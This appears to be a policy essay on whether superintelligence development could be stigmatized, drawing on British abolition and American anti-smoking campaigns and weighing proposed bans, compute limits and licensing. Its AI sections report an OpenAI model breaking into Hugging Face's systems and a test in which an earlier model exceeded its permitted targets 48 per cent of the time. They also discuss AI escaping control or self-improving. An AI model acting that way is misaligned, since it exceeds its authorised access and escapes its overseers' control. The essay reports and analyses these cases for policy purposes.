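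Burke and Fishel (2020), in *A coal elimination treaty 2030*, propose to stigmatize coal itself, including old plants, through a treaty that could be modeled on the nuclear weapons ban. Countries that built early would lose their advantage, but the largest users would have to give up plants they rely on. The nuclear ban has not led any nuclear-armed state to make a similar sacrifice by giving up its weapons.

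## How did slavery and smoking become shameful although they were widespread?

Slavery and smoking are the strongest evidence that a widespread activity can become shameful. In 1805–06, slave-grown sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income. In 1965, more than two in five American adults smoked. Today no government defends slavery, and some smokers hide the habit from their doctors. By contrast, the owners of old coal plants have mostly escaped disgrace, partly because so many people use their electricity.

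### Why the abolitionists started with the ships

According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but there was no real campaign against it until the 1780s. Hardly anyone in Britain defended slavery on principle after a 1772 court ruling, which people widely took to free any slave who set foot there. When Thomas Clarkson, a young abolitionist, visited Bristol in 1787, everyone he met seemed to condemn the slave trade, but nobody thought of abolishing it.

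That May Clarkson had formed a committee in London with eleven other men, nine of them Quakers. In June they discussed whether to attack the slave trade, slavery itself or both. They expected that ending the trade would eventually end slavery too, because planters who could not buy more slaves would have to take better care of those they had. The trade was also an easier target. Parliament clearly had the right to regulate commerce, but perhaps not to interfere inside the colonies. Planters could not complain that ending the trade took their property. The navy and the customs could stop a ship, but nobody in London could make a remote plantation obey a law. Harmer's chronology of the campaign records that Granville Sharp wanted the committee to oppose slavery as well, but the others refused.

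Each slaving voyage had a port, an owner, a captain and a crew list, so Clarkson could investigate one voyage at a time. The crew list of the *Brothers* showed that 32 sailors had died on its last voyage. Witnesses told him that its captain had poured hot pitch on the back of John Dean, a free black sailor. James Arnold, a ship's surgeon, described a sick boy whom the officers left without food until he died on the ninth day. Arnold swore to his evidence before Bristol's chief magistrate.

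Clarkson also told retired slave captains that the trade laboured under "such a stigma" that they should come forward and clear its name if they could. None came forward, and they avoided him in the street. Shame was probably not their main reason, since some still owned shares in slave ships and others may have feared incriminating themselves.

A government inquiry produced a 900-page report, but witnesses before later committees contradicted one another, according to UK Parliament's history of the campaign. One captain said he knew nothing of kidnapping. The campaigners' pictures were harder to dispute. A diagram of the Liverpool ship *Brookes* showed more than 400 people lying packed together. Josiah Wedgwood's pottery works designed a seal with a kneeling African in chains, which people wore on cufflinks and carried on snuffboxes, according to Spartacus Educational's *Society for the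 Abolition of the Slave Trade*. Most Britons would never see a plantation, but a picture of a ship let them see how directly a captain's decision caused a victim's suffering.

### Twenty years for the trade, forty-six for slavery

In 1791–92 abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men. The House of Commons passed abolition bills in 1792 and 1793, but the House of Lords set them aside. War with revolutionary France then made every reform look dangerous. In February 1807 the Commons finally voted, by 283 to 16, to end the British slave trade, according to *William Wilberforce* (2024), CEME's account of the campaign's leader in Parliament.

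Contrary to the committee's expectations, conditions for slaves in the colonies did not improve, and slavery continued until abolitionists attacked it directly. Their core supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), many of whom gained the vote in 1832. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to free the colonies' slaves, though most had to go on working for their old masters as "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament paid the owners £20 million and the slaves nothing, so it evidently still regarded slaveholders as people losing property.

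Shame worked much better on Britons than on foreign governments, which did not follow Britain's example as quickly as abolitionists had hoped. Slave traders escaped the British navy by changing flags and shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Britain used treaties, bribes and finally force, including a short war against Brazil in 1850. Cuba, the last large importer, began to enforce its own ban in 1867.

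Even in Britain, the stigma attached first to trading slaves and then to owning them, but much less to buying what they produced. High duties on slave-grown sugar cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Parliament then began to equalise the duties, and Britons bought more sugar from Cuba and Brazil. Lancashire's mills spun cotton grown by American slaves until the Civil War.

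### Did Britain give up something it no longer needed?

Slavery would be a poor counterexample if Britain had given up very little by abolishing it. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already declining and that abolition suited British capitalism, but Kaufmann and Pape consider this argument discredited. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. By 1850 Britain's share of sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent.

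Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost British society about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, nearly eight times the share that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. The separate losses they list add up to nearer 2 per cent. Most of these losses are business that Britain would have done if it had kept trading in slaves. The patrols, courts and diplomacy cost only 0.05 per cent. About 5,000 Britons also died, many of them sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

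Self-interest still played a part. Abolitionists argued that the trade killed British sailors and that Africa had better things to sell. Only about thirty members of the Commons were firmly committed to the cause, and Kaufmann and Pape think it succeeded in 1807 largely because conservative leaders wanted to look responsive to the public and saw abolition as a safer concession than giving more people the vote. But self-interest does not explain why Britain paid for naval patrols against the trade for decades. Some members of Parliament tried to end the patrols to save money. Gwee and Tan, whose research is summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that others voted to keep them mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

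### From private habit to public offence

Smoking among American adults fell from 42.4 per cent in 1965 (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025*, 2026) to 9.1 per cent in 2025, according to preliminary survey results (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, 2026). In a separate Gallup poll, 11 per cent of respondents smoked cigarettes and 17 per cent smoked marijuana (Brenan, *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, 2026). The stigma therefore seems to attach to tobacco more than to inhaling smoke.

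At first the case against smoking was about harm to the smoker. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, reported that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men. By 1980 the share of adults who smoked had fallen to about a third. Smokers could still argue that they were harming only themselves. That argument weakened in 1981, when the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that, in a large group of Japanese women who did not smoke, those married to heavy smokers had died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those married to non-smokers. Tobacco companies disputed the finding, but in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke could cause lung cancer in healthy non-smokers.

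This gave governments a reason to ban smoking in particular places. Congress banned it on short domestic flights from 1988, and California banned it in most workplaces from 1995. Bystanders can't see how much damage a stranger's smoke is doing, but they can see someone breaking a smoking ban and treat that as a proxy for harm, much as "no new coal" serves as a proxy for emissions. One smoker interviewed for *I'm not strong enough; I'm not good enough* was walking past an outdoor restaurant when a diner screamed that he couldn't smoke within four metres of food.

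The blame then spread to places that no ban covered. A parent in *Stigma and Smoking in the Home* described having smoked a dozen cigarettes a day at home as "horrendous". But bans did not shame everyone. Some younger smokers in *It's my business, it's my body, it's my money* found smoking more sociable once they had to go outside together, while a 69-year-old man complained that he could no longer mix with "decent society".

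### How much did disgrace contribute?

Fortune (2026) attributes the long decline in smoking to taxes, higher prices, bans, education campaigns and the falling acceptability of smoking in public. Their effects are hard to separate because they often happen together. California, for example, raised its cigarette tax and had to spend a fifth of the revenue on tobacco control, according to the National Academies.

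Price alone probably explains little of the decline among adults. The economists Rees and Sacks report that in most studies a 10 per cent rise in price cuts the share of adults who smoke by between 1 and 3 per cent. Even at the top of that range, the price would have had to rise about 170-fold to produce the whole fall since 1965. This calculation is crude because it applies an estimate for small price changes to a very large one, but it suggests that much of the fall had other causes. Rees and Sacks also find that smoking bans in workplaces, bars and restaurants have small effects at most, so if the bans mattered, they probably did so by changing what people thought of smoking.

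*Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking* tries to measure disapproval from people's answers about where smoking should be allowed. Disapproval and price had similar, independent effects on consumption. If all Americans came to disapprove as much as Californians, consumption would fall by 15 per cent, the same as after a tax rise of $1.17. *Youth smoking, cigarette prices, and anti‐smoking sentiment* (DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues, 2008) compares young people in different American states. After accounting for each state's hostility to smoking, it found that price had little measurable effect on whether young people smoked, while hostility seemed to matter. Both results may partly reflect low smoking rates causing disapproval, because people disapprove of smoking more easily where few people smoke.

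Stigma affects individual smokers less predictably. *The downside of tobacco control?* (Evans-Polce, Castaldelli-Maia and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 30 studies and found that nearly all smokers knew that others looked down on them. Four studies reported only good effects, such as quitting, four only bad ones, such as relapse or isolation, and five both. Some smokers agreed that smoking was disgraceful but thought this applied to other people, such as those who smoked around children. Stigma may do more to stop people from starting, and to win votes for taxes and bans, than to help people who are already addicted.

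### What the two cases share

| | Slavery in the British Empire | Smoking in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First target | The slave trade | Smoking in shared places |
| Violation that others could count | A slaving voyage | A lit cigarette where a ban applied |
| Victims | Africans, and sailors on the ships | Non-smoking spouses, children and colleagues |
| What people could do instead | Buy dearer sugar grown by free workers | Smoke outside, use nicotine gum or quit |
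| Time taken | 46 years from the committee to the emancipation law | About 60 years, and 9 per cent of adults still smoke |

In both cases, as the theory predicts, campaigners identified victims and a violation that could be counted within a continuous activity. Their first demands also left most of the activity alone. The 1807 ban on the slave trade let planters keep the slaves they had, and the ban on smoking on short flights let passengers smoke after landing.

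Neither slavery nor smoking was quite as widespread as it seems. Most Britons ate sugar, but few owned slaves, and slaveholders had only about 20 to 36 firm supporters in the Commons in the years before 1807. Even in 1965, most American adults did not smoke. People who condemned slave captains or smokers usually did not have to give up the same activity themselves. An activity that nearly everyone takes part in would be harder to stigmatize, and these two cases provide little evidence about whether that can happen.

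The theory did not predict everything. If people condemned only what is easy to give up, Britain would have stopped paying to suppress the slave trade long before 1867. Smokers would have defended their habit, yet in most studies of the question they accepted the unflattering view of it. The stigma also spread beyond its first target, from slave ships to slavery itself and from the aeroplane cabin to the home. For slavery, at least, this took a second campaign and a wider electorate. "No new coal" has not yet spread to old plants in the same way.

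### Harm that has already happened

Abolitionists had testimony from a surgeon who had watched a boy starve, and Hirayama's smoking study counted women who had died. People who want to stigmatize attempts to build superintelligence mostly fear something that has not happened, so they have no comparable witnesses or death records.

Abolitionists also warned of a future catastrophe. Many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and some thought the loss of the American colonies in 1783 was such a punishment. Kaufmann and Pape judge that fear for the country's fate was the abolitionists' strongest concern and made them willing to bear the cost. An expected harm can therefore move people to make large sacrifices. But this fear moved people who already believed in such a God, and the campaign still needed the evidence from the ships to persuade others.

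Both campaigns also had decades to fail and try again. Parliament dropped abolition of the slave trade in 1793 and passed it in 1807, although ships carried hundreds of thousands of enslaved people across the Atlantic in between. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its strongest critics believe, people who fail to stop it the first time might not get a second chance.

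## Does AI progress contain a break at which others could object?

Abolitionists could count slaving voyages, and a diner can see a stranger light a cigarette. Anyone who wants to object to a superintelligence bid needs something similarly observable, such as a stage in making a model, a sudden jump in what models can do, or an accident.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Developers start making one with pretraining, in which the model works through a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next piece from the pieces before it. Perplexity measures how unsure the model remains about the next piece. A perplexity of 2 means it is as unsure as someone calling a coin toss, and pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argues that most other techniques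 in AI only harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

Next, reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant, according to Kaplan. This can change a model a great deal. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the general index of ability. The company then tests the model, lets its staff use it, releases it and keeps updating it.

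| Stage | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The chips and power that a very large run needs |
| Reinforcement learning | Almost nothing |
| Testing | Invited testers see the model for a short time |
| Staff use | Almost nothing, unless the company reports it |
| Release | Customers can try the model from a known date |
| Updates | A series of new versions |

Outside testers don't see much. METR (2026) had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Even a release can be spread over time. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on launch day and to paying users over the following days, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

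The start of a large pretraining run and the model's release are the easiest moments to put a date on. But when a run starts, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Developers can use loss to forecast its general strength, but not its particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). By the release, people can find out what the model can do, but it already exists and customers are waiting for it.

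### A steep line without a step

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. By then the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

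At that rate it grows tenfold in a year but by less than 5 per cent in a week, so no single week looks like a turning point. More than a billion people use AI, and most of them experience this growth as improvements to something they already have.

Governments could still agree to object when a model's time horizon reached, say, 24 hours, but they would struggle to agree on when that had happened. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's timings of human workers were off by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. If the newer estimate of 27 hours is equally uncertain, the true figure could be 12 or 62 hours.

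Equal distances on METR's chart also don't represent equally difficult steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

OpenAI's pretraining record does contain a bend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models, which the company scored on how well they predicted its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

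The bend may also have an ordinary explanation. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, and that two years of research then produced gains all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said something similar in public at the time. But outsiders did not see the figures until 22 November, nine months after the bend. By then they could only object to something OpenAI had already done several times.

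### Seven months ahead of trend

The best-documented jump of 2026 was in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of a model's ability to exploit software flaws. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval, three to thirteen months).

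The gain in finding unknown flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

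The model still alarmed people in power. Anthropic had privately warned senior officials before announcing it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *5 Takes on Mythos* mentions that Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, voiced concern. A think tank paper, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk. In June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such skills out of attackers' hands.

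These responses mostly concerned protecting software and deciding who should have access. They are poor evidence of stigma because those responding treated the model as a danger to prepare for, not as something its maker should be ashamed of.

Still, an event can focus attention without being a real break in progress. The podcaster Rob Wiblin is undecided about whether people exaggerated Mythos's abilities, but he suggests in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the model alerted them to what was already becoming true. Like the thermometer in Harvard Square, such an event can be a shared signal without being accurate.

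An earlier jump attracted less alarm. Late in 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight candidate curves and found that on three of four measures these models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Customers had been using the models for well over a year by then.

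### What the atomic bomb had that AI lacks

The atomic bomb was a far larger break than Mythos Preview. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the jump at around a thousand years of progress at the historical rate. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, with hacking skills in April that were expected by November on the earlier trend.

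Grace attributes the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power to the move from chemical to nuclear reactions, two sources of energy with nothing in between, and sees no obvious analogue in AI. Even when the smallest nuclear weapons were no more powerful than conventional ones, opponents could still condemn them for using a nuclear reaction. A model that is seven months ahead of trend works in much the same way as earlier models, so opponents have no such difference to condemn.

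### Superintelligence by ordinary steps

Many researchers expect AI to take over research gradually. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. If superintelligence comes this way, each system will differ only a little from one that people already use.

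Uneven abilities would make it even harder to say when superintelligence had arrived. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR asked models to design tests for its research, and none of the tests was good enough to use. While such weaknesses remain, someone can always say that superintelligence has not arrived, even if AI is far ahead of people at most other work.

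Declaring that a milestone has arrived may not give others a point at which to object. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was here. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentioned this in half a sentence, then reviewed the model as an engineer "you can hire for <$6 an hour". That focus is unsurprising in a newsletter for people who build software, and many readers may not have believed Brockman. Still, the company's announcement evidently did not oblige anyone to respond.

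On this view, outsiders could see most of what was happening and object at any point, but they would have difficulty all choosing the same point. They might also have little time, because gradual progress can be fast. If METR's trend continued for three years, the time horizon would double ten times, from 27 hours to about fourteen years of full-time work. Smoking, by comparison, took about sixty years to become as disreputable as it is now.

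### A sudden break inside a company

On the other view, progress speeds up sharply once AI can do AI research, because better AI makes research faster, which produces still better AI. Suppose the first big improvement takes six months. If each later one takes half as long as the last, the second takes three months and the third six weeks, and any number of them fit within a year. If each takes a quarter longer instead, the second takes seven and a half months and progress slows down. So a small change in how much each improvement helps with the next could determine whether progress is gradual or explosive, and nobody knows how large that effect is.

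In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. They called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

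Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer but considers an explosion "far from inevitable", partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back even an unlimited number of AI researchers.

A break in AI progress would be dramatic, but it would happen inside a company. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. The reason they gave most often was that selling such a system would help competitors. Some doubted that companies could afford to hold their models back, since they have to show investors growing revenue. Others thought that insiders would leak the news.

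Access to a developer's evidence doesn't settle whether a break has occurred either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. If a break took only months and outsiders learned of it as late as they learned of the bend in OpenAI's record, it might be over before they heard about it.

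Others would therefore have to object beforehand, based on a forecast. Lifland and colleagues did so within days of seeing one estimate, but they had worried about an intelligence explosion for years. People who were not already worried could point to the estimate's wide range and wait for a better estimate.

### Could an accident supply the event?

A serious accident would have a date and victims, which gradual progress lacks, and the blame can spread to other countries. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 their government had closed all of the country's few reactors. France, which got most of its electricity from reactors, kept building them. AI has more than a billion users, so its position is closer to that of French nuclear power.

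The AI incidents of 2026 caused much less harm, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a disaster. In one of them, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its permitted targets. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. By the time outsiders might have organised against OpenAI, it was selling a more capable model that it could present as the remedy.

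This is a reasonable way to treat a fault, and the new model is probably safer in that respect. But it means people blamed the escape on poor containment, as they might blame a crash on bad brakes, rather than on the attempt to build ever more capable systems. An attack by human criminals using AI would be even easier to separate from that attempt, because most people would blame the criminals.

If AI progress is gradual, there may be several accidents before superintelligence, and campaigners could learn from their failures as the abolitionists did. If AI research suddenly takes off, the first serious accident might come too late to help them. Campaigners can't count on an accident, but they can decide in advance which act they would want to stop after one. If they wait, the company responsible will probably propose a narrower remedy before they agree on their own.

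## Which acts could a norm against superintelligence forbid?

Campaigners who want to choose which act to condemn without waiting for an accident already have at least seven proposals, from owning a superintelligence to building a large data centre. The cases of gas, coal and slavery suggest judging each proposal by whether outsiders can see the act and would agree that it had happened, how easily a company could get round the rule, and how much of the ordinary AI that people use the rule would also condemn.

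### Owning a superintelligence

The simplest rule would forbid anyone to have a superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

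How much Bernie Sanders's bill forbids depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by his Senate office, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A strict reader could apply this to models already on sale. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports a narrower test in the bill, under which the system must beat people in most domains or tasks. People who agree on what a 2026 model can do might therefore still disagree about whether its maker broke the law.

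A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to what critics fear, but nobody could be sure that a system had this ability until the system used it. By then the owner might be too powerful to shame, or might have lost control of the system. An owner could also keep a superintelligence secret, or deny that it qualified.

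Britain has a similar proposal, a bill introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The government declined, and backbench bills of this kind rarely become law without its support.

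### Announcing the aim

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes its demand for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year.

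The Statement does not specify when work on AI becomes the development of superintelligence. The clearest evidence outsiders have is often what a company says about itself. For example, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

Announcing a plan to build superintelligence is easy to stigmatize because anyone can read the announcement without inspecting a laboratory, and condemning it doesn't affect ordinary chatbots. But it is also the easiest act to avoid. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki already describes one of the company's main priorities as automating scientific discovery, which includes building AI researchers to improve AI. If "superintelligence" became a shameful word, companies could use phrases like this and keep using all their chips, just as some eugenicists renamed their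 journals and kept their aims.

If stigma led companies to stop saying that they aim to build superintelligence, they would probably find it harder to attract investors and ambitious researchers. But outsiders would also lose one of their few clues to what the companies intend.

### Training above a limit

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

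The limit on unmonitored chips supports these thresholds. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone trying to reach 10^24 within 100 days would have to hide about 290 chips. Inspectors with access to the chips could therefore probably agree on whether someone had broken the rule.

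Agreeing on the training limit is harder. The draft treaty forbids training above 10^24 operations, the Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on models above 10^25, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. All three are round numbers, and none is an obvious place to stop. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so they chose a low limit and would let governments change it later. This is sensible for a regulation, but people are unlikely to feel horror when someone exceeds a limit that officials expect to change.

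Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^25. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Such research can be done by a few people thinking and running small experiments, which is much harder to recognise than a hall full of chips.

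The limit would also have blocked some fairly ordinary models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so they would mostly lose improvements they had never seen. People may accept that more easily than losing a tool they already rely on, much as "no new coal" was easier to accept than closing old plants.

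### Letting AI do AI research

In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This rule addresses the fear that AI might improve itself faster than people can follow.

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about limits of this kind. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 agreed to an interview. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 thought automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewees were divided on "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed.

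Even supporters of red lines saw difficulties. A precise limit, such as a score on a test, may have little to do with the danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One researcher at a leading company said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another participant pointed out that a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see how a crude rule works.

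Almost all participants favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far AI has taken over research. Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, and AI was much less capable at the time of the interviews. Still, it is striking that people so worried about a danger doubted that anyone could define its boundaries.

A transparency rule would give outsiders evidence but no definite act to condemn, because a company could truthfully report that AI did nine-tenths of its research and still comply. Failing to report would be a discrete act, but few people would find it shameful.

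A rule that people must direct AI research is vague in the same way as a requirement for "meaningful human control" over weapons. A manager who approves a hundred AI-designed experiments in a morning is directing them in some sense, so a company could comply by employing someone to approve them. The rule might also forbid ordinary programming tools, since some of the code they help people write goes into the next model.

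### Reaching a named ability

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers suggested examples, including AI that copies itself without permission and AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, but left governments to choose the limits.

So far, governments have mostly prohibited uses of AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 countries where nobody builds the most advanced models. Prohibitions there concerned what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and only 22 per cent of all provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues object that enforcing a ban on uses has to wait for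 harm. The same is true of the taboo on gas, but someone who fears that a superintelligence could escape control can't wait for its first misuse.

Outsiders can't see a model's abilities as they can see a factory. Someone has to test for them after a company has built the model. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that a developer therefore has to create a dangerous system to find out whether it is too dangerous to create. Testers also disagree about what their results mean. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on how to model the risks. A general-purpose model has far too many uses for anyone to list most of the ways it might fail, as engineers can for a reactor.

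A company may also control the tests of its own models. In August 2026, shortly after OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for one of its models, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, treats this as evidence that nobody is ready. OpenAI later rated the model Critical, so the reported change did not prevent an unwelcome finding, but outsiders still had to take the rating largely on trust.

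How much ordinary AI a norm would condemn depends on which ability it forbids. Few people would object to a ban on models that copy themselves onto strangers' computers. But the skill that lets a model break into a bank's computers also lets it find their security flaws before a thief does, so a ban on that skill would prevent both uses.

### Building data centres

A large data centre is the closest thing in AI to a new coal plant, and some people want a similar rule against building more. U.S. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), proposed in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI.

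A national norm against building new data centres would draw a visible and fairly clear line, but data centres are a poor proxy for superintelligence. They also store hospital records and run online shops and video calls. Companies could keep improving their models in the centres they have, or build new ones in other countries.

People also object to data centres for different reasons. According to Gizmodo, the conditions for lifting the moratorium would include government approval of AI systems before release and protection against higher electricity prices, worse climate change and lost jobs. A company that built its own solar farm would address one of these objections without changing its models. The local ballots on data centres that American towns held in November 2026 had a similar limitation, because residents may vote against the noise or the electricity bill without thinking about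 superintelligence. A town can also only keep a data centre off its own land, and the company can look for a site in the next county.

### Working without a licence

The Sanders and Casar bill would immediately halt work on models trained with 10^25 operations or more. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such models, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

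A licence turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Officials can argue in private over hundreds of measurements, but the public needs to know only whether the company has a licence. A drink-driving conviction does the same with blood alcohol levels. Outsiders could easily check whether a product on sale was licensed. Checking an unreleased model would be harder, and the licensing department would still need a way to count computing operations.

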